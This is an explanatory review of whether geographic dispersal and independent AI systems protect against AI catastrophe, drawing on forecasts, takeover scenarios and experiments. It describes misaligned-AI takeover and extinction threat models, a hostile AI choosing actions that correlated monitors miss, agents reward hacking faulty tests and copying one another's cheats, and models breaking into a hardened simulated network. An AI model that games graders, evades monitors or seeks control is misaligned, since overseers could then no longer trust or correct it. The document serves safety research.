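The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", most of whom had earned that name through accurate predictions about the near future. They estimated the chance that misaligned AI and other hazards would each cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance that each would cause extinction, which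 the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of a catastrophe gives the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. Geographic dispersal mainly lowers this chance, which is *e* in the three-layer defence model. The next table shows it for nuclear war, disease and AI, using median forecasts. The forecasts for nuclear war come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, those for disease from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and those for AI from a summary the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar.

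| Hazard | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
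| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

For every kind of catastrophe, both groups expected that some people would usually survive. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but their ratio for AI was almost ten times their ratio for nuclear war, so they thought AI was more likely to kill everyone. The experts' ratio for AI was 3.6 times their ratio for nuclear war. The ratios may be higher for AI because an AI system could pursue the survivors.

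The experts gave engineered pathogens a higher ratio than AI or any other hazard. If they are right, living far away could protect people about as poorly from an engineered pathogen as from a hostile AI. But only seven experts on biological risk answered those questions, so each of their medians is one person's estimate. The experts' ratios for different hazards also come from different people, because each group rated its own subject. The superforecasters' figures for AI and nuclear war are more comparable because the same group answered both sets of questions.

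### Why forecasters expect survivors

In their written explanations, participants gave distance as one reason to expect survivors. On nuclear war, some pointed out that most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and that people live on isolated Pacific islands and the Arctic tundra. On AI, some argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

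They gave other reasons too. Some doubted that a nuclear winter would happen at all, and its absence would spare people in crowded countries as well as remote ones. Others expected humans to fight back against an AI, or thought it might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Williams had no such explanations for the forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from disease, because the institute asked only for numbers, fearing that discussion would spread dangerous ideas.

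The ratios therefore cannot show how much of the expected survival is due to distance. The superforecasters' ratio for natural disasters other than disease was about 9%, higher than for nuclear war, even though disasters such as asteroid impacts do not target survivors. A ratio also depends on how severe the typical catastrophe is. If most wars that pass the 10% threshold kill 15% of humanity, few will end in extinction, wherever people live. To isolate the effect of distance, somebody would have to ask forecasters how their answers would change if people were more concentrated or more spread out.

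The tournament's extinction forecasts also leave out existential catastrophes that some people survive. If an AI system killed half of humanity and ruled the rest forever, for example, the outcome would count as a catastrophe but not an extinction. The ratio for AI may therefore understate how often a disaster would end humanity's prospects.

A refuge that usually failed against AI could still lower the risk of extinction as much as one that always worked against nuclear war, provided that a refuge could protect people from AI at all. By the superforecasters' medians, a refuge that prevented one in five AI extinctions would lower the risk of extinction by 0.076 percentage points, while removing all of the extinction risk from nuclear war would lower it by 0.074. By the experts' medians, the refuge would need to prevent 18% of AI extinctions to match the benefit of removing the nuclear risk.

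### How far to trust the ratios

Dividing one median by another can give a misleading result. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.04% and 0.1%. Their individual ratios of extinction to catastrophe are 50%, 1% and 1%, but dividing the median chance of extinction by the median chance of catastrophe gives 2.5%, which matches none of their forecasts.

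The answers also varied with who gave them and when. Because accuracy could not be judged until 2100, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting the others' forecasts. Hadshar gives separate results for the fifth of each group that did this best. Their medians imply a ratio for AI of about 5% among superforecasters and 8% among experts, far below the 18% and 25% for the full groups, though the top fifth of experts included only five people. For natural pathogens, both groups' extinction forecasts fell about tenfold during the tournament, while their catastrophe forecasts changed much less.

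The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), on the public forecasting website Metaculus, avoids the problem with medians because forecasters directly estimate the probability that a catastrophe will kill at least 95% of humanity. That would still leave about 400 million people alive, which is far short of extinction. For AI, Metaculus has shown 30% at one time and 22% at another, around August 2025. Its figure for nuclear war was 5% in 2024. These forecasts again place AI well above nuclear war, although Metaculus users were more worried overall than the superforecasters and experts. In 2024 the users gave a 30% chance of the population falling by a tenth within five years at some point before 2100, whereas the median forecasts for a catastrophe from any cause in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* were 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts.

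### Forecasts since 2022

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion between the two groups hardly changed the views of either, despite rewards for sharing good arguments.

Later events have not shown whether the superforecasters or the experts judge distant risks better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked 38 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the participants who did well had no shared view of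 the long-term risks.

The 2022 forecasts for AI also depended on assumptions about when advanced systems would arrive. The superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a new panel in May and June 2026 and published the results as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale. The published results include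 no forecasts of extinction, so they can't be used to update the ratios from 2022.

They do, however, suggest how much of the danger *No Place to Hide?* leaves out. The median expert attributes about 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. In the rapid case, a country chosen for its resilience to the review's seven hazards would be prepared for at most about a third of the risk, plus whatever part of the AI risk takes the form of an ordinary cyberattack or epidemic. Panellists disagreed about how large that part is. Some thought AI would play a role in almost any catastrophe, while others saw war and disease as substantial dangers in their own right.

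## The argument that distance does not protect against misaligned AI

A remote country with plenty of food might survive a nuclear winter, but many researchers doubt it would be any safer than other places from a misaligned AI system. They argue that copies of the system could spread quickly over networks that reach almost everywhere. The system could search for survivors and adapt to their defences. Once in control, it could also stop them from rebuilding, and the danger might never pass.

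In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict that if anyone, anywhere, uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's companion website, they add that the consequences would very likely extend beyond one planet. Their story includes tiny drones carrying botulinum toxin and machines that extract hydrogen from stars. They call these details speculative, but are more confident that a superintelligence would come close to the limits of what physics allows.

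### What Hassabis told Musk

Over lunch at SpaceX's rocket factory in about 2012, Elon Musk reportedly told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that he wanted to settle Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that and was speechless (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023, *Ego, fear and money*).

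Other accounts differ. In a 2017 Vanity Fair version, which Financial Advisor repeats, Musk suggests Mars as a "bolt-hole" from rogue AI, and an amused Hassabis answers that the AI would simply follow people there. In Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), Hassabis adds AI to Musk's list of threats to civilization, but the article does not mention AI following anyone to Mars. In Windows Central's *DeepMind Thinks AI Will Do All the Work*, Hassabis recalls asking Musk what would happen if AI was the thing that went wrong. The accounts agree that Hassabis saw AI as a danger but differ on who first connected it with Mars.

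In October 2014 Musk said publicly that Mars would not be a good escape route from AI, according to Fortune (2014). Yet Isaacson describes him wondering in 2023 whether there was time to build a lasting colony there before AI destroyed civilization on Earth.

### Copying, reaching and searching

In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which was only 376 bytes long, infected more than 90% of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes. Advanced AI systems are much larger. Copying a system of a trillion bytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 13 minutes, and the copy could run only on computers with enough specialized chips. Such a system would need more than seconds to spread around the world, but even a few hours would give people far less warning than most epidemics do. A ship takes months to reach Mars, so the voyage would work as a quarantine for people, but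 the same system could be transmitted there in about 15 days at 6 megabits per second.

More than two billion people are still offline, and nobody can hack a village that has no computers. But an AI system that hacked everything else could still harm the village if it controlled something physical, such as weapons, robots, or a laboratory that could make a pathogen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) emphasizes the difference between intelligence and access. A system can excel at science and still have little influence outside the setting where people use it.

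The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. But this conclusion may not hold for long. AI abilities are changing quickly, and Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously without human direction.

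Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation examined whether AI could cause human extinction. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American, they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They concluded that AI could cause extinction but that doing so would be extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. They considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Dispersal therefore makes extinction harder but, based on RAND's conclusion, does not rule it out.

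An AI system trying to kill everyone could search for survivors repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 isolated groups survive an attack, and each search finds and kills 99% of those that remain. The first search would leave about ten groups. After the second, the chance that any group was still alive would be about 10%, and after the third it would be 0.1%. Starting with 10,000 groups would raise the chance after three searches only to 1%. Real groups might do better, because those that escaped the first search would tend to be the best hidden. Still, having many groups gives much less protection against repeated searches than against a hazard that strikes once.

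Refuges are designed to outlast a hazard. Soot eventually falls out of the stratosphere, and people may develop a vaccine against a new disease, but an AI system that controlled the world's industry might stay in control indefinitely. It might also have a reason to prevent recovery. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first.

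If Soares is right, the system would have a reason to attack any refuge that rebuilt advanced technology. Survivors who posed no such threat, such as a few hunters on a remote island, would have the best chance of escaping attack, but they would be the least able to restore civilization soon, which is the purpose of a refuge.

### Settlements that stop listening

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall disputes Ord's view that the risk from misaligned AI is almost completely correlated between planets. Rendall points out that sending an AI system to another world by radio requires somebody there to receive it. Some groups might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and then refuse all contact.

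Rendall accepts that this isolation would be imperfect. Even twentieth-century totalitarian governments could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at persuading people to tune in. But some settlements might use their own superintelligent systems to block contact, while others might abandon modern technology or lose it in a disaster. With enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a minority of them survived.

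Both methods have serious drawbacks. A settlement that built its own superintelligence would have to align it, which Earth had failed to do, and could create the danger it had tried to escape. Abandoning technology might be possible on a planet with breathable air, but it would kill everyone on Mars.

The commenter titotal raised a different objection, that an AI system trying to kill the settlers would not need a receiver because it could send an automated killer probe, which would be far easier than sending a human colony.

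Rendall replied that with about ten settlements in the solar system, there was a reasonable chance that some would cut themselves off. A superintelligence would need strange motives to attack them and would have to do so across a great distance. If the settlers could detect a probe in time, they might have the advantage. Rendall acknowledged that a settlement that had gone back to premodern technology would not have this advantage.

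In titotal's view, distance within the solar system would hardly matter. Present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and colonies there would be more fragile than communities on Earth, so a system able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably destroy the colonies too. This seems right if the system controls Earth's industry and the colonies are small, because the colonies' advantage as defenders would have to make up for an enormous difference in resources.

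A head start towards another star might not protect colonists either. At 1% of the speed of light, they would need 400 years to reach a star four light years away. Machines that need no air or food might travel at 10% and get there in 40 years, so they could leave 300 years after the colonists and still arrive first.

On motive, titotal partly agreed with Rendall and thought it very unlikely that all misaligned systems would want to hunt down tiny remnants of humanity. But if a system had no reason to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean, some humans would survive even without space settlements. If it wanted to turn all available resources into computing power, it would have a reason to attack both the Sentinelese and a colony on Pluto. Space settlement would help mainly if the system wanted Earth's resources but did not think those of other worlds were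 worth the trouble.

### Deliberate killing and indifference

An AI system could kill people in remote places without looking for them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and do not care about people, people tend to die as a side effect. For example, factories and solar panels might take over farmland. Remote land might be among the last to be taken over, but people there would remain safe only if the expansion stopped.

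Waste heat would affect remote places sooner, because it would warm the whole planet. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much from the Sun. Suppose an AI system expanded industry so quickly that energy use doubled every year, perhaps with nuclear fusion. In less than 13 years, the planet would have to get rid of twice as much heat as it does now.

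The heat a planet radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling the heat Earth radiates would eventually raise its average surface temperature from about 15°C to almost 70°C. After ten years, the waste heat would be enough to cause about 11°C of warming, close to the level at which Sherwood and Huber calculated that most currently inhabited places would be too hot to survive outdoors. The oceans would delay the warming, while extra water vapour in the air would probably increase it. An island would be no safer than a continent, but a colony on Mars would escape this danger.

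A system might instead move its industry into space, where it could collect far more sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy it collects by less than a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, and says Arnault would refuse. But many rich people give small sums to causes they care about only slightly, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would care even slightly about Earth.

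Ryan Greenblatt thinks that a misaligned AI might spare many humans if it cared about them even slightly. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay a superintelligence's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The concern might come from its training, or from trade with other beings who valued human survival. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average.

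Whether slight concern for humans is enough depends on whether the system considers the fraction of its resources needed to keep them alive or the absolute amount. A billionth of everything it could reach might still be an entire galaxy, and a system that only slightly preferred humans to be alive might prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt means a system willing to devote a small fraction of its resources to people, however large those resources are. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Resources for Chapter 5*, say that AI is unlikely to care about humans even a small amount. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%, far below Greenblatt's estimate of about 85%. No direct evidence can settle this yet, because nobody has observed what a superintelligence does with such power.

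Greenblatt's figures can also help show where distance might matter. The table gives his estimate for each cause of extinction, assuming a takeover. The estimate for killing people to gain or keep power also assumes that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. The last column is an inference from the causes and does not come from his notes.

| Cause of extinction | Probability | Would living far away help? |
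|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Hardly, unless the expansion stopped early |
| Killing people to gain or keep power | 5% | Perhaps, because remote groups pose little threat |
| Wanting to kill people | 4% | Only if the system could not find or reach them |

Most of the risk comes from industrial expansion, where distance on Earth helps least. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Distance might do more to reduce deaths in a takeover that stopped short of extinction, since a system trying to disable governments and armies would have less reason to attack a remote village. But if a system protected people in shelters while it used the rest of the planet, people in Paris might be as safe as people on an island.

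### What isolated survivors would escape

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that people often conflate when they talk about AI eliminating humanity: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Collapse is irreversible if the survivors can never restore a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way of regaining it, even if people remain numerous and prosperous.

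Geographic dispersal helps most against extinction. Because people are widely spread, anyone who predicts extinction must explain how AI would destroy governments and industry, and also how the last survivors would die. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that evidence of one outcome is not automatically evidence of another.

Survivors could keep a collapse from becoming permanent if they had enough people, knowledge and freedom to rebuild, though recovery could take centuries. A refuge would be particularly useful if an AI system wrecked civilization and then stopped working, perhaps because it still depended on power stations run by people. The danger would then pass, as it does after a pandemic.

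Isolation offers little protection against disempowerment. An island community might govern itself, but it would have no say over the rest of the world, and it would stay independent only as long as the AI system allowed it to.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk into two parts:

existential risk = *C* × (1 − *Q*) + *D*

Here *C* is the probability that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the probability that humanity then avoids all three outcomes. *D* is the probability that one of the outcomes happens without such a catastrophe. They give no numerical estimates, but suppose that *C* is 10%, *Q* is 80% and *D* is 3%. The total risk is then 5%. If refuges raised *Q* to 90%, the total would fall to 4%, but even perfect refuges would leave the 3% from *D*. Keeping people alive would not by itself raise *Q*, because the survivors would also need the ability to rebuild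 and control over their own future.

### Losing control without an attack

*D* includes the possibility that people gradually hand over control themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could replace people in all these roles, institutions would have less reason to consider people's interests, even if no AI system was trying to seize power.

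Changes in one part of society could reinforce changes in another. Companies that relied on AI would have money to lobby for laws that favoured more automation. A government that raised most of its revenue from those companies would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do today. If machines also replaced police officers and soldiers, the government would have less to fear from strikes or protests. Elections might continue, but voters would have less power to enforce the results.

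Institutional dispersal could speed up the transfer of decisions to AI. Suppose that letting AI make most economic decisions adds three percentage points to a country's yearly growth. After 30 years, its economy would be about 2.4 times as large as it would otherwise be. A government that kept people in charge might fear falling behind its rivals, and companies would face similar pressure from competitors. Each choice to rely on AI could make sense on its own, but together these choices could leave people with little control.

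This would be a common-cause failure even though no country attacked another and no AI system crossed a border. Competition would push separate governments towards the same mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the governments' failures could become even more alike if they used the same AI models.

One objection is that delegation need not be permanent. People already rely on experts and machines for many decisions, and they can usually change the rules or take back control. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore say that dependence amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have lost every realistic way to reverse it. Reversal would be harder if nobody still had the necessary skills or if an essential service would fail without AI. Neither obstacle is necessarily permanent, since people could relearn the skills or build a replacement.

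People might also keep control through the AI systems themselves. Systems that did what their users wanted could warn people when they were losing influence and help them agree on limits. People might also continue to own the companies that used AI. This objection is strong if the systems are aligned and ownership is widespread. If a few people owned most of the systems, they might keep control while everyone else lost it. That would be a serious loss of freedom for most people, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control to AI.

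A third objection is that competition does not force every country to copy the strongest one. The American economy is about a hundred times as large as New Zealand's, yet New Zealand governs itself. A country that limited its use of AI could also remain independent if more powerful countries did not use their advantage to dominate it. It might preserve skills and institutions that others had lost, and show them that they could manage with less automation.

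However, New Zealand's independence depends partly on other states respecting its borders, and governments run largely by AI might not respect them. Large countries could reduce this risk by agreeing to keep people in charge of armies, courts and public budgets. But, as with cuts in carbon emissions, each government might gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it.

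## Experiments on whether separate AI systems fail independently

Several companies build advanced AI systems, so if one company's system is misaligned, the others' systems might check its work, warn people about it or refuse to help it. That protection would be strongest if the systems failed independently. But programmers 3,000 miles apart made overlapping mistakes in the 27-program experiment, and AI developers train their systems on much of the same text with similar methods.

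Systems can fail together because their developers built them alike, because one system influences another, or because they all depend on the same supplier.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make the same mistake. They took the models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and, when two models both got a question wrong, checked whether they had picked the same wrong answer.

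| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

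Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison, though, because question writers include tempting wrong answers, and two students who had never met might choose the same one.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. According to the researchers' regression, two Helm models from different companies choose the same answer on 60% of the questions they both miss if their accuracy is average, and on 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy raises agreement from about 40% to 45%. Some of this increase may come from the test rather than the models. Accurate models miss mainly the hardest questions, where one wrong answer may be especially tempting. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer may also be marked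 as making the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants suited various jobs, and compared some of the ratings with the researchers' own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for pooled harvests, averaging the ratings of 20 such models would reduce the typical error by only 18%, compared with 78% if the models erred independently. The true correlation may be lower, because any misjudgment by the researchers would make all 20 models look wrong in the same direction.

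The researchers then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to select the best quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen at random. Any competent judge would presumably have rejected some of those applicants as unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model underrated was much less likely to get a better result elsewhere than the number of firms would suggest.

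### When one AI system checks another

Developers use AI systems to grade and monitor other AI systems because people cannot read everything the systems produce. How well this works depends partly on how often the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks.

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance alone, be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured only the agreement beyond chance. They started from an existing formula:

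(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the formula would give 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. Both would then be wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if they were independent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and including each model's confidence in each option.

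Researchers had nine models judge the answers that 39 models wrote to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Chinese Qwen family judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

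Choosing a judge from another company does not remove this bias, because models from different companies can also resemble each other. Kim and colleagues explain that the bias arises when a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have made the same mistake.

The same problem would weaken a system of several AI monitors. If three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and half of those misses are common to all three, about 5% of dangerous actions get past every monitor, compared with 0.1% if the misses were independent. A hostile AI system could raise that percentage by choosing actions that all three monitors tend to miss.

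Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both they and Kim's team studied models from before mid-2025, which were much weaker than today's. If the trend has continued, the most capable systems, which people most need to check, are also the hardest to check with a different model.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI systems that behave well alone may fail together once they are in contact. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents ran on six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and main analysis of each experiment before starting it, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

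Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

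In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In a later one, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One example was often enough, as the results for three OpenAI models show:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
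|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high starting rate for GPT-5.6 Luna probably reflects the wording of the instructions. In another experiment with that model, when agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases, even though nobody had cheated before them. Without that sentence in the instructions, they cheated in 4 of 68.

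These results are evidence of contagion as well as a shared flaw. Vaid gave agents the same model, task and rule, and changed only what they could see of other agents' work. A shared flaw alone would lead agents to cheat at the same rate with or without contact. The two causes also reinforce each other, because copies of one model are all susceptible to the same bad example.

Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from a single agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when they were clustered, meaning that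 an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to each other. Epidemics also tend to spread more slowly through clustered populations, but 12 networks are too few to establish the difference. The task also matters a great deal, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings worked better, especially early ones. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one that the automatic check had already accepted.

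Separating agents also reduced the spread of cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Keeping agents' working records separate may therefore prevent some failures, but it also stops agents from building on one another's work.

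A laboratory task of this kind cannot show whether agents would copy more serious misconduct. The offence was minor, no honest solution could pass the test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first example of cheating. An agent that cheats on a broken test might still refuse to help another agent sabotage a power station or escape human control.

The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and five of the six commercial models came from OpenAI. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In a mixed team, such agents might slow the spread of cheating. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So we can't yet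 assume that one company's models will resist every bad example that affects another's.

### Why separate laboratories may train the same fault

Laboratories that never shared models or data could still build systems with similar faults if they trained them in similar ways. Most now use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The fear is that this produces reward-seeking, where a model pursues whatever its grader will score highly instead of the task its developers intended.

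Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model.

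Suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts during training, spread evenly across ten kinds of task. Training can then reinforce a trick that works on only one kind about 100 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, that falls to once. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, could help with every task, so training could reinforce it 1,000 times in either case. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking win out over narrower tricks even if it is very rare at first.

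But trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and varied training should strengthen it too. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where the grader rewards something the user would not want, such as code that passes a faulty test. The argument also requires that what a model learns on one task carries over to others. If both conditions hold, two laboratories with different tasks and graders could still end up with the same fault, because both sets of training would favor reward-seeking even though the task-specific tricks would differ.

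Training can also spread traits that no grader rewards. Suppose half of a model's attempts sound confident, and these score 0.6 on average, while the rest score 0.4. If training weighted each kind of attempt by its average score, the confident share would rise to 60%, even if tone had no effect on the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In its simplest simulation, a trait that accompanied good answers became more common and one that accompanied bad answers became rarer, although neither trait affected the score. Laboratories that reward the same skills could therefore spread the same accompanying traits without noticing.

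Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model from another developer, and did not find the effect. This result does not refute the first, because Olmo's developers may have trained it differently or less intensively, but it shows that reinforcement learning does not always produce measurable reward-seeking.

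There is stronger evidence that laboratories share the broader problem of reward hacking. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported it in recent models. Safety training may hide some of the similarity. In a forum comment, the Apollo researcher Bronson Schoen argues that Claude shows the same behaviour as OpenAI's experimental versions when Anthropic lets it exploit realistic tasks without further safety training. If so, better safety training could make companies' systems less alike, but a flaw in that training could expose what the systems have in common.

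### Breaking into one network many times

Independent institutions need computer networks that an attacker cannot take over all at once. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI had spent five months designing and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasizes that the network's builders had left no deliberate way in, unlike in an earlier test.

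Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' use for hacking. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A real company might notice an intruder during the 15 hours and shut it out. The missing safeguards matter less when the danger is a misaligned system, which might not respect them.

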